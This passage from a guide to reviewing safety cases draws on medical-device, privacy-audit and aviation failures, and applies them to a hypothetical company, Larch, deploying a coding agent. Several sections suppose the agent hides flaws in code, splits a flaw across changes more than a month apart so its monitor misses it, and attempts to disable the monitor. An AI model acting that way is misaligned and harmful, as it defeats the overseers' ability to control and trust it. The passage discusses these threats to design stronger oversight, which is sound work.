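For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two of the researchers separately read three real safety cases and marked faulty reasoning. They then compared notes and agreed on which faults were genuine.

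| Safety case | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Found by both | Different faults in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The first reviewer marked a third fault in the waste case, which the two later agreed was sound reasoning.)

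All three cases contained faults, some of them important. The argument in the airspace case was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was safe, but it did not cover what happens when one region's controllers hand an aircraft to the next. The case about vertical distance gave four statements in support of the claim that the design of pilots' training was valid, but only one was about the design's validity. The other three stated that parts of the training had been specified.

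The reviewers agreed on very little. In the case about vertical distance, their lists differed partly because one type of fault kept recurring and the first reviewer stopped marking it after a few instances. But they also found 13 faults of other types, and none of these appeared on both lists.

Overlap like this can give a rough idea of how many faults both reviewers missed. In the airspace case, the second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10 faults, or 40%. The second reviewer found 8 faults altogether, so if those were also 40% of all the faults, there would be about 20 in total. The two lists contain 14, so about 6 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from how many animals they catch twice.

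The estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that each reviewer works independently. Obvious faults tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Even so, it gives Larch's reviewers another reason to read alone. If they discuss the case first, their lists will agree because they talked, and the overlap will no longer be useful for estimating how many faults they missed.

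Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five existing lists of fallacies to give safety reviewers a list of 33, sorted into eight groups. One is arguing from ignorance, as when an author says that no other hazards exist because nobody has found any. The argument becomes acceptable if the author describes a thorough search. The list is a useful prompt, but it leaves out deliberate deception and wishful thinking. Wishful thinking is excluded because people are unlikely to write that a claim is true because they want it to be. A company with a product to sell may be prone to both, so reviewers also need to look for what the argument omits.

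### The missing evidence on whether any of this improves safety

Finding faults in a document does not necessarily make the system safer. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found almost no research on whether safety cases are worth what they cost. The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, and success stories from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. The three researchers work at York, where much of the method began, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits.

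They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed technical standards, and under what conditions. Producing a safety case takes money and attention that engineers could spend on other safety work. But a fair comparison is very hard to arrange, because no company will build the same system twice to compare the approaches. They therefore want researchers to start by observing how engineers use safety cases and to work out how the cases might improve safety. For example, writing a safety case might help mainly by making engineers understand their own system, in which case automating the work could remove the benefit.

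It should be much easier to test whether reviewers can find faults. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacies in safety arguments, to see whether the list of 33 improved their accuracy. Larch could run a similar test on its own reviewers by planting five faults in a copy of its safety case, such as a deleted side-claim or a citation to a test of the wrong model version. If the reviewers found only two, a clean report from them would be weak evidence that the real safety case was sound. The planted faults might be easier to find than real ones, though, so a good score would be less informative than a bad one.

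### Keeping a record of each defeater

A review produces a long list of doubts, and people forget why they raised them or what settled them. Gohar and colleagues designed their defeater cards for this. Each card answers six questions: what, who, when, where, why and how. Larch's card for the split flaw might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | The agent could split a flaw across changes more than a month apart, which the monitor never reads together |
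| Who raised it? | An outside reviewer with a background in software security |
| When? | While checking the logic, before approval, for version 2.1 of the agent |
| Where does it apply? | To the claim that the review stops at least 19 in 20 planted flaws |
| Why does it matter? | The case runs for three months, and the agent can find the first half of the flaw by reading the code |
| How did Larch respond? | The monitor will read all changes since March 1, and Larch will repeat its split-flaw test. The monitor may miss more when it reads more. Larch must reopen the question if it extends the case beyond May 31 |

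Reviewers, too, must justify their objections, in the "why" entry. Gohar and colleagues want every doubt to come with a reason and a defined scope, partly to discourage frivolous doubts. Their cards also record the exchange between reviewer and author, including replies that failed.

Good records may also help a company notice when old doubts become relevant again. Google DeepMind's case was meant to cover the immediate successors of the tested models for four months. Anyone extending it to a later model would need to know which doubts the company had settled with test results and which it had set aside because the model was not yet capable enough.

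### Using AI to look for defeaters

Argument review is slow and needs scarce experts, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues gave the cost of manual review as a reason to have software look for fallacies. More recent studies use language models. Gohar and colleagues cite some in which models suggest defeaters and people judge them, and others on whether models could help review whole cases. They observe that most research on finding defeaters covers the period when developers first write a case, and little covers later audits and updates.

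A language model could help in step 4 by going through every claim in a long document and suggesting ways each might fail. It would also produce many objections that are irrelevant or already answered, and people would have to sort them. Some of the most important doubts depend on facts that are not in the document. A model could flag from Larch's text that a one-month window does not cover a three-month case, but it could not detect that the engineers had started approving changes without reading them.

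Larch could measure how useful a model is by giving it the copy with five planted faults and comparing its list of faults with the human reviewers' list. Larch should not use the coding agent or another copy of the same model for this. If the agent were willing to hide flaws in code, Larch would have no reason to trust it to point out flaws in the argument for letting it write code.

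## Checking the file against the product, with the record of medical devices

A sound argument is no use if its evidence describes something other than the product. A reviewer who reads only the developer's documents may never discover the mismatch. Medical regulators know this problem well, because the companies that make implants and pumps also write the safety documents for them.

To build a risk file, a device maker lists the hazards, works out their possible causes, chooses and tests controls, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's body, one hazard is an overdose. A nurse might set the flow rate too high or enter the wrong drug concentration. *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011) reproduces part of a hazard analysis in which a built-in library of drug limits guards against the first mistake and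 a barcode scanner against the second. The maker must then show that both controls work.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. In Europe, "notified bodies" make that decision, as Cohen (2012) explains in *Notified bodies*. Most are private certifiers, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own.

### Approved silicone in the file, industrial silicone in the implants

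The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system, meaning its procedures for design, purchasing and manufacturing. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017).

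TÜV Rheinland saw PIP's written procedures and its design documents, which named an approved silicone. It visited PIP eight times from 1998 onwards, always by appointment. It did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). PIP's founder later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud by showing that PIP was not buying the silicone named in its file.

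According to a summary of its ruling, the European Court of Justice (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the maker's business records. The certifier had to investigate only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. This rule gives little protection against a maker that hides problems well, because a certifier that reads only what the maker provides may never find such evidence.

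The court also held that certifiers exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Those courts have disagreed. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that every German court that had ruled by the time it was published had found TÜV Rheinland not liable. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. An appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

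### Offering a fake hip to fourteen certifiers

In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented an artificial hip called the Changi TMH. They based it on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Posing as the manufacturer's representatives, they presented the design to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that they concluded some certifiers cared more about attracting business than protecting patients. One certifier told them it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

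The certifiers saw paperwork for a hip implant that did not exist. That alone proves little, because a certifier would not expect to handle the product before giving a quotation. Sales conversations are also weaker evidence than finished assessments, and we cannot tell from the investigation how many certifiers would have approved the implant. More seriously, the recalled design did not deter all of them.

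A maker that can choose its certifier needs to find only one that is lenient. Suppose each of 14 certifiers had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous hip implant, and their decisions were independent. A maker that applied to each in turn until one approved the implant would have about a 51% chance of success (1 − 0.95^14). Certifiers also know that they may lose customers by being strict. *Europeans are left to their own devices* (Cohen and Billingsley, 2011) reports that the device industry praised the European system for approving products faster than the American one.

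### Test results copied from other tests

The FDA also depends on data that device makers supply, though it does not compete for customers. Makers often hire laboratories to check, for example, whether a device's materials poison cells or irritate skin. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions*, the FDA (2024) warned that a growing number of these laboratories were fabricating results or copying them from other companies' submissions. It told makers to verify all such results themselves, even those from laboratories in its accreditation scheme.

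One of the laboratories was Mid-Link, in Tianjin, China. FDA inspectors who visited in early 2024 found that in several studies, many test animals had gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. Mid-Link's president and a study director agreed that this was impossible. The study director explained that when the scales did not settle, technicians took the previous day's weight and added a bit. According to FDA's warning letter, *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the laboratory's own investigation had already found this practice, but the false weights had still gone into the final report.

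The inspectors also found problems they would not have learned about from any report. Bandages meant to hold test patches against guinea pigs' skin had fallen off into the bedding, so the patches had not stayed against the skin for the whole test. Staff had not recorded this. Someone writing up the study could still have truthfully reported that the animals showed no reaction.

Later the FDA compared Mid-Link's reports with one another. It found that cell tests from different dates had identical or nearly identical results, and that guinea pigs in different studies had the same sets of starting weights. In February 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it would reject all data from the laboratory until Mid-Link had dealt with the problem. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists a second Chinese laboratory under the same ban.

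Each of these reports might have looked normal on its own. The FDA acknowledges that a single device maker may be unable to tell when a laboratory has copied data from someone else's submission. A regulator that receives thousands of files can compare them, which is a strong reason to let at least one reviewer see raw data from many companies.

In June 2026 the FDA (2026) concluded that a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou, had also copied or falsified results. Several of its studies of different device parts had identical tissue findings, and staff had used photocopied record sheets with the observations already filled in. The company blamed a pathologist who had since resigned. Its study director had checked the number of tissue slides but not read them, and called this common practice. The FDA replied that the director had signed the records and was responsible for them.

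### What happened when the FDA asked for safety cases

Infusion pumps had a long record of faults, including software errors, dead batteries and alarms that did not sound. Some of these faults had killed patients. In 2010 the FDA published draft guidance that asked makers to submit a safety case with each new pump. American regulators had not officially encouraged the method before.

Most pumps reach the US market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Ensuring patient safety and benefit in use of medical devices* criticizes this process because the earlier devices did not themselves have to be shown safe or effective. It also notes that 510(k) accounts for the highest proportion of device recalls, though this is partly because so many devices go through it. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises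 the US government, recommended replacing the process.

Comparison with an earlier product can also hide a gradual decline. If each new pump fails 5% more often than the last and reviewers still accept it as equivalent, the tenth successor will fail 63% more often than the original (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A safety case can prevent this by setting a fixed limit on the failure rate.

An FDA branch chief thought the first safety cases had "not been particularly successful", according to The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). Weinstock, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that the FDA was finding too few "stepping stones" between evidence and claims.

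His slides give an example. A maker claims that it has dealt with the danger of a pump's battery running out, and its evidence is a test in which the alarm went off on time. To support the claim, the maker also has to show that staff can hear and recognise the alarm on a real ward, and that they will have long enough to plug the pump in. An alarm that goes off too early can also fail, because a busy nurse may ignore it.

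The FDA drew on its experience of reviewing these cases when it wrote its final guidance, issued in 2014. It asked makers for a separate argument that the hazard analysis was complete, and for reasons why their pass marks were strict enough. FDA reviewers also check a maker's arguments against reports on pumps already in use. If a maker claims in its safety case that nurses will hear the alarm, but hospitals keep reporting that they don't, the reviewer has evidence against the claim from a source other than the maker.

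Safety cases can also help a reviewer decide what to look at. In the interview *Assurance Cases* (Weinstock and Miller), Weinstock explains that an FDA reviewer has about 90 days and far more material than anyone could read. The argument in a safety case shows which evidence matters most, so the reviewer can examine that evidence closely. But the maker writes the argument and can steer the reviewer away from weak evidence, so the reviewer should also choose some of the evidence to examine at random.

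The FDA's pilot programme covered 30 submissions from April 2010 to August 2012. *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that makers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but that the FDA cleared more pumps, fewer makers withdrew their applications and the FDA's review time did not change significantly. These results describe the review process, and the FDA does not report whether the pumps in the pilot harmed fewer patients. More clearances could mean better pumps, better explanations or easier approval.

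Estimates of the work involved also differ widely. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) estimated that a safety case would take 112 hours. One commenter put it at 560 hours for an experienced team, or ten hours for each of 56 hazards. Another surveyed makers and found an average of nearly 13 months of one person's work. Much of the gap arises because the FDA left out the hazard analysis and testing that makers already had to do. The agency also based the hourly cost on the wages of marketing managers and lawyers. If marketing managers and lawyers write the safety case, it is unlikely to change how engineers design the pump.

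### What Europe changed, and what it cost

The European Union replaced its old rules in 2017 with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It deals with most of the weaknesses described above.

| Weakness | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| The certifier reads documents but does not check the product | It must test samples of devices during unannounced audits. For the highest-risk devices it also checks, where appropriate, that the materials bought match the number of devices made |
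| The maker knows when the certifier is coming | At least one unannounced audit every five years |
| The maker looks for a lenient certifier | The maker must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another certifier refused. Officials from other countries and the European Commission help to assess each certifier |
| The maker relies on similarity to another company's device | For implants and other high-risk devices, the maker needs a contract giving it full access to the other company's technical file |
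| The test data may be wrong | The certifier must carry out adequate tests itself or ask the maker to do so |

The check on materials would have suited the PIP case well. Several thousand implants need a known amount of silicone, and a company that has bought too little of the approved kind must be using something else. The check in the last row is weaker, because a certifier that asks the maker for another test may get results from the same laboratory.

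For some high-risk devices, including many implants, an independent expert panel may also give an opinion on the certifier's assessment of the clinical evidence. The certifier can depart from this opinion but must justify doing so. The panel works mainly from documents, so it can catch a bad judgement more easily than a false record.

Stricter rules reduced the number of certifiers, and only about 20 had qualified when the regulation began to apply. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, by the European Commission's count. In 2023 the EU feared that hospitals would run short of devices, so it let many older ones stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. These devices kept their certificates from the less thorough system that the regulation was meant to replace. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the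 regulation, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

An AI regulator could face the same shortage if it required thorough checks before enough people could do them. It could start with the riskiest systems and with checks that take days rather than months.

### Making the same checks on an AI model

Three outsiders have reviewed the argument in Larch's safety case for its coding agent. To check whether the safety case matches the agent itself, they would need access to Larch's servers and test records, on terms agreed beforehand.

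The reviewers start by checking whether the model Larch tested is the one its engineers use. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The reviewers compute a hash of the tested file and another of the file on the live server. If the hashes differ, so do the files. If they match, the reviewers still have to compare the agent's instructions, tools, memory settings and monitor, because any of these can change what the agent does. The FDA's guidance on pumps similarly asks makers to test the complete system and, if they test only some configurations, to explain why the results apply to the others.

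The version of a model that a developer tests may not be the version it releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its model Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download.

Some differences are deliberate. Larch ran one of its tests on a copy of the agent that it had trained not to refuse, so the copy's hash will not match. The reviewers need the training records to confirm that the copy came from version 2.1, and some evidence that the extra training did not make it worse at the task. A reviewer without access to the weights can send the same prompts many times to both versions and compare the answers. A clear difference shows that the systems are not the same, but similar answers do not prove that they are the same.

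The reviewers should repeat the identity check on a later day that Larch does not know in advance, because an engineer could easily switch on the agent's memory after the review without realising that this invalidates the safety case.

Next the reviewers rerun part of the test in which Larch's review caught 197 of 200 planted flaws. The reviewers, not Larch, pick 40 of the 200 at random, and engineers who have not seen those flaws look for them. If the true miss rate is 1.5%, as Larch's result suggests, three or more misses in 40 would happen only about 2% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to ask what had changed. The reviewers should also add some flaws of kinds that Larch did not test.

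The reviewers can also borrow the check on materials. Larch's server logs record how often the agent ran, much as PIP's invoices recorded what it bought. If the logs show 260 test runs and the report covers 200, the reviewers should ask about the other 60. Larch may have used them to develop its prompts, or they may have crashed, but Larch may also have left out runs that went badly.

Finally, the reviewers read the raw transcripts. Mid-Link's false weights were obvious in the records of individual animals but would have disappeared in an average. If ten of Larch's 197 recorded catches were really misses, the true miss rate would be 13 in 200, or 6.5%, above the safety case's limit of 5%. Reviewers who read 20 of the 197 records, chosen at random, would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the ten. They would need to read 50 to have a 95% chance. Software can search all 197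 for identical passages first, as the FDA did with the laboratory reports.

Transcripts can also change what a result means even if nobody falsified anything. Larch reported that its agent failed in all 30 attempts to disable the monitor. If the transcripts show that the agent's tools crashed in six of them, Larch has only 24 valid failures, and the upper bound on the agent's success rate rises from 9.5% to 11.7%. The reviewers should ask Larch to rerun those six tasks before they accept either figure.

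## Getting a weak assessment corrected, with the record of privacy assessments

Larch's reviewers can ask the company to rerun six tasks, but Larch could ignore them and start using the agent anyway. Privacy regulators have faced this problem since 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Under the GDPR, an organisation must write its own assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU.

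### How the author's rating decides who reads the document

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment to describe systematically what it will do with the data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people's rights and freedoms, and set out its measures against those risks. If the organisation has a data protection officer, a specialist who advises it on privacy law, it must ask for the officer's advice, but the officer cannot stop the project. Under joint guidelines from Europe's privacy regulators, an organisation that rejects the advice should explain why in writing.

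The regulator normally sees the assessment only if it opens an inquiry or the organisation consults it under Article 36. The organisation must consult the regulator when its own assessment shows a high risk. Article 36 refers to high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, but in practice the British regulator looks at the risk that remains after safeguards.

The author's rating therefore decides whether the regulator reviews the project before it starts. If the author rates the remaining risk "high", the organisation may have to wait up to eight weeks for the regulator's advice, or fourteen for a complex project, whereas a "medium" rating lets it start at once. A little optimism about a safeguard is enough to lower the rating, without anyone lying. The regulator can impose a fine if it discovers the problem later, but it may never check. AI safety frameworks can create the same incentive,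 since a developer that judges its model to be just below a danger threshold avoids the safeguards that the threshold would trigger.

Recent reforms have not removed this incentive. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the duty to write assessments, which an earlier bill would have replaced with a lighter one. The act lets the regulator make an organisation pay for a report by an approved outsider, which could help in an inquiry. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a common template for assessments and EU-wide lists of the projects that need an assessment. A template would make it harder to leave out a section, but an author could still fill it with unexplained ratings.

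Organisations do not have to publish privacy assessments, so researchers cannot easily grade a representative sample the way they did with environmental statements. Inquiries and court cases provide much more detail, though they probably overrepresent bad assessments.

### Five versions of one assessment at Snap

In February 2023 Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Only paying subscribers could use it until Snap opened it to everyone in April, and about 35% of its daily British users in that period were aged 13 to 17. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain in May, according to *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

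The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes what happened to Snap's assessment. Snap completed the first version three days before launching the chatbot to subscribers and the second six days before opening it to all British users. When the ICO informally asked in May to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". After the ICO formally demanded it, Snap sent a fourth version, then redacted copies of the earlier three, and handed over unredacted copies in June.

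In October the ICO provisionally found that all four versions were inadequate. It proposed to make Snap stop processing British users' data for the chatbot until the ICO confirmed in writing that a revised assessment met the legal requirements. Snap sent a fifth version less than seven weeks later.

| Requirement | First four versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the processing | No number of users, and no clear account of how advertising used their data | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft do with the data, with user numbers and storage periods |
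| Assess necessity and proportionality | Did not consider how generative AI might change what people share | Compared the chatbot with search engines and similar services |
| Assess the risks | One-word ratings without reasons | Reasons for each rating, and a separate assessment for users aged 13 to 17 |
| Set out measures | Said that unnamed policies virtually eliminated one risk | Specific safeguards, their expected effect, and the alternatives Snap had rejected |

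All four early versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch because of that rating. Snap said the rating was a mistake. According to a senior executive's signed statement, staff had settled on "medium" at meetings in February, someone recorded it wrongly, and the team repeated the error in three more versions without noticing. The ICO remarked that this fitted poorly with Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation. If the explanation is right, Snap's checks missed an error in one of the document's most important ratings four times. The ICO also had to rely partly on Snap's word for what the document should have said.

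Another error concerned a safeguard. The first three versions of the assessment said that a notice told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved this instruction to a support page and did not explain why in the assessment. It added a revised notice to the app in late December 2023, about four weeks after the date from which the ICO counted the assessment as compliant.

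The ICO was satisfied with the depth of the fifth version of Snap's assessment but made no finding on whether its conclusions were right. For example, Snap concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious about what they told the chatbot than about what they typed into a search engine. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered this question but did not endorse Snap's answer.

The fifth version should also have explained an important difference between two of its ratings. Snap rated the likelihood as "probable" and the severity as "significant" both for teenagers seeing unsuitable content and for users sharing sensitive data, such as details of their health. Yet it rated the overall risk "high" for the first and "medium" for the second. The difference may be justified, because "probable" in the second case described the chance that Snap would receive such data, not the chance of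 harm.

The ICO's threat of a halt worked quickly, but it came after the chatbot had been running for more than seven months. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without ordering Snap to do anything. Another company could reasonably conclude that it can launch with a poor assessment and improve it if the regulator complains.

### A police assessment that rested on a wrong premise

Snap could satisfy the regulator largely by doing a more thorough assessment, but South Wales Police could not solve its problem with a longer document. The force used cameras to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a member of the public, challenged this in court with support from the campaign group Liberty.

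The force had written an impact assessment under a British law that applies the GDPR's requirements to policing. The High Court accepted it in 2019. The court asked whether the force had used reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry, and an assessment would fail if its basis was "demonstrably false" or the work was "clearly lacking". *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, on the barristers' blog Panopticon, describes the force's documents as having only just passed.

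The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020. GDPR Report's *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules* (2020) explains that the force had no clear guidance on where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist. The court held that this left officers too much discretion, so the interference with people's privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the court declared that the assessment therefore did not comply with the law either. The force had considered privacy rights, but it had not properly assessed the risks of giving officers so much discretion or set out measures to deal with them.

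The court still found the use of the cameras proportionate, because the benefits outweighed the interference. A project can therefore be defensible overall while its assessment is inadequate. The force had to change its rules on watchlists and locations before it could correct the assessment. Similarly, Larch has to change how it uses its agent to answer its reviewers' counter-case about the 60 copies, because explaining its old calculation more clearly would not answer it.

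### How an assessor approved Facebook's controls

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in April 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook’s privacy protections a pass*.

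Facebook had known for more than a year that a researcher had given personality profiles of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The SEC (2019), the US financial regulator, alleged that the researcher and the firm privately confirmed this to Facebook within days of a press report. In June 2016 the researcher told Facebook that he had also sold the firm much of the underlying data, which covered about 30 million users. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC or was required to.

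PwC's method made it easy to miss. Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that Facebook and Google chose a kind of audit called an attestation, in which the company's managers make assertions about its privacy programme and the assessor looks for evidence that supports them. Google's programme consisted of seven points, including that the company had a written programme and employees working on it. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certification to a high jump over "a bar of their own design".

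If a company asserts that it has a strong password policy, an assessor can confirm this by reading the policy, but a tester would try to set up an account with a weak password. Gray adds that the FTC's privacy cases have mostly come from problems that companies overlooked or did not properly disclose, and an assessor who starts from management's assertions will rarely find those.

The Department of Justice (2019) described similar gaps in its complaint against Facebook. Facebook's platform had more than 36 million outside apps in 2012. Facebook used an automated tool to check that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but did not check whether the policy met Facebook's rules. An assessor could have tested that tool, found that it worked, and learned almost nothing about what the apps did with people's data. The complaint also alleges that when developers broke the rules, Facebook's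 response depended partly on how much money they brought in, and that Facebook did not tell its assessor this. Facebook settled without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

PwC could have asked Facebook for a list of every known violation by a developer in the previous two years, then checked how Facebook handled a random sample of them. A truthful list would have included Cambridge Analytica, and comparing the cases of large and small developers might have shown that Facebook treated them unequally. Facebook could have left cases off the list, but a false answer to a direct question is easier to prove and punish than a failure to volunteer information.

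PwC's first report, in 2013, included a caveat about device makers that had access to users' data, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. But the report's overall verdict was favourable, as were the verdicts of PwC's next two reports, so readers had little reason to follow up the caveat.

By 2019 the FTC was investigating and PwC had changed its view. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC found Facebook's procedure for handling privacy incidents badly designed. PwC could not complete its work, but said it would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough. The change seems more likely to have come from PwC looking harder than from Facebook's controls getting worse after 2017, because the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules inconsistently since 2012.

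Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted stricter terms, which the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out:

- No finding may rely primarily on what Facebook's management says. The assessor must name the evidence and explain why it is sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor.
- The FTC can reject Facebook's choice of assessor, and Facebook cannot remove one without the agreement of a committee of independent directors.
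- If Facebook knows of a safeguard and decides not to use it, it must record its reasons.
- The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers in the room. After each two-yearly assessment they also go through serious problems left over from earlier ones, and management must present a plan for fixing what the assessor found.

Two FTC commissioners dissented from the settlement, and critics told The Hill that it created a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business model. An assessor working under the new order did report problems, according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. A report of problems is more useful than another clean report, but it is not evidence that Facebook's users have more privacy. The order's rules on assessments set deadlines for reports and meetings but none for fixing the faults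 an assessor finds.

### A procedure for closing findings

Larch can use these cases to decide how to handle its own reviewers' findings. It starts by keeping them in a single list, each with a rank, an answer and a date.

| Finding | Rank | Larch's answer | Answer due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty copies of the agent could plant flaws before Larch withdraws it | Serious | Hold every change for a day before it goes live | February 10 | Open until the reviewers have tested the hold |
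| The monitor never compares changes made more than a month apart | Serious | The monitor will read all changes since March 1 | February 10 | Open until Larch repeats its split-flaw test |
| The agent could write weak tests that let engineers' own mistakes through | Moderate | Engineers will write the tests themselves | February 17 | Closed. The reviewers confirmed that the agent can no longer edit tests |
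| The hazard analysis has no date | Minor | Larch added the date | Next version | Closed |

The reviewers rank each finding as serious, moderate or minor. A serious finding, if correct, would mean the decision is not justified. A moderate one would leave part of the case without support, but the decision could still stand. A minor one affects only clarity. The reviewers set the rank because an author has an incentive to choose "moderate" over "serious", just as with "medium" over "high". Reviewers may be tempted to call everything serious to protect themselves, so they must name the claim at stake and explain how the finding would change the decision. If Larch disputes a rank, a board member who neither wrote nor reviewed the case settles it and records the reason.

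Larch can answer a finding by changing the product, supplying more evidence, showing that the finding is wrong, making a smaller decision or accepting the risk, but replying "Noted" does not count. Larch cannot close the finding about the six crashed tests by saying that it has repaired the tools, because the reviewers need to read the six new transcripts. The head of engineering can accept small risks, but only the board can accept one that exceeds its limit of 1 in 100 per quarter.

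Larch must answer each finding by its deadline, but the reviewers do not have to agree with the answer by then. If they did, Larch could reply on the last afternoon and press them to approve it. If Larch misses the deadline for a moderate finding, the finding becomes serious. If Larch cannot resolve the serious findings by March 1, it postpones the start date.

Engineers get no access to the agent while a serious finding is open. Larch should enforce this through its permission settings, which someone outside the engineering department should control. If a serious finding comes up after the agent is in use, Larch suspends the agent until the finding is resolved. The board can override the block, because managers with no legitimate way to proceed would press the reviewers to lower the finding's rank instead. The board must do so in writing and tell the reviewers.

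Larch should also tell its board how many serious findings are open and how long the oldest has been open. The percentage of findings closed can mislead, because Larch could close 19 of 20 and report 95% even if the remaining one is the only serious one.

**Recording changes.** With each new version of the safety case, Larch should list every change to a claim, rating, safeguard or piece of evidence, with the reason and the finding that led to it. Anthropic has revised its risk assessment after comments from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and a list like this lets readers see what such comments changed. The reviewers can use software to compare the two versions and catch any unlisted change.

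Snap's rating of "high" never changed, so comparing versions would not have caught it. The reviewers should also ask the people who made each important rating to confirm it again, and should check that every safeguard in the document still exists in the product.

They should look especially closely at any claim that has become narrower. Larch could have answered the finding about weak tests by adding a sentence that excludes tests the agent writes from the safety case. That would be acceptable only if the engineers also stopped using those tests.

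## Choosing reviewers who are competent and independent

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed and reached a very hot air pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which took about four years to write and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

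The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable".

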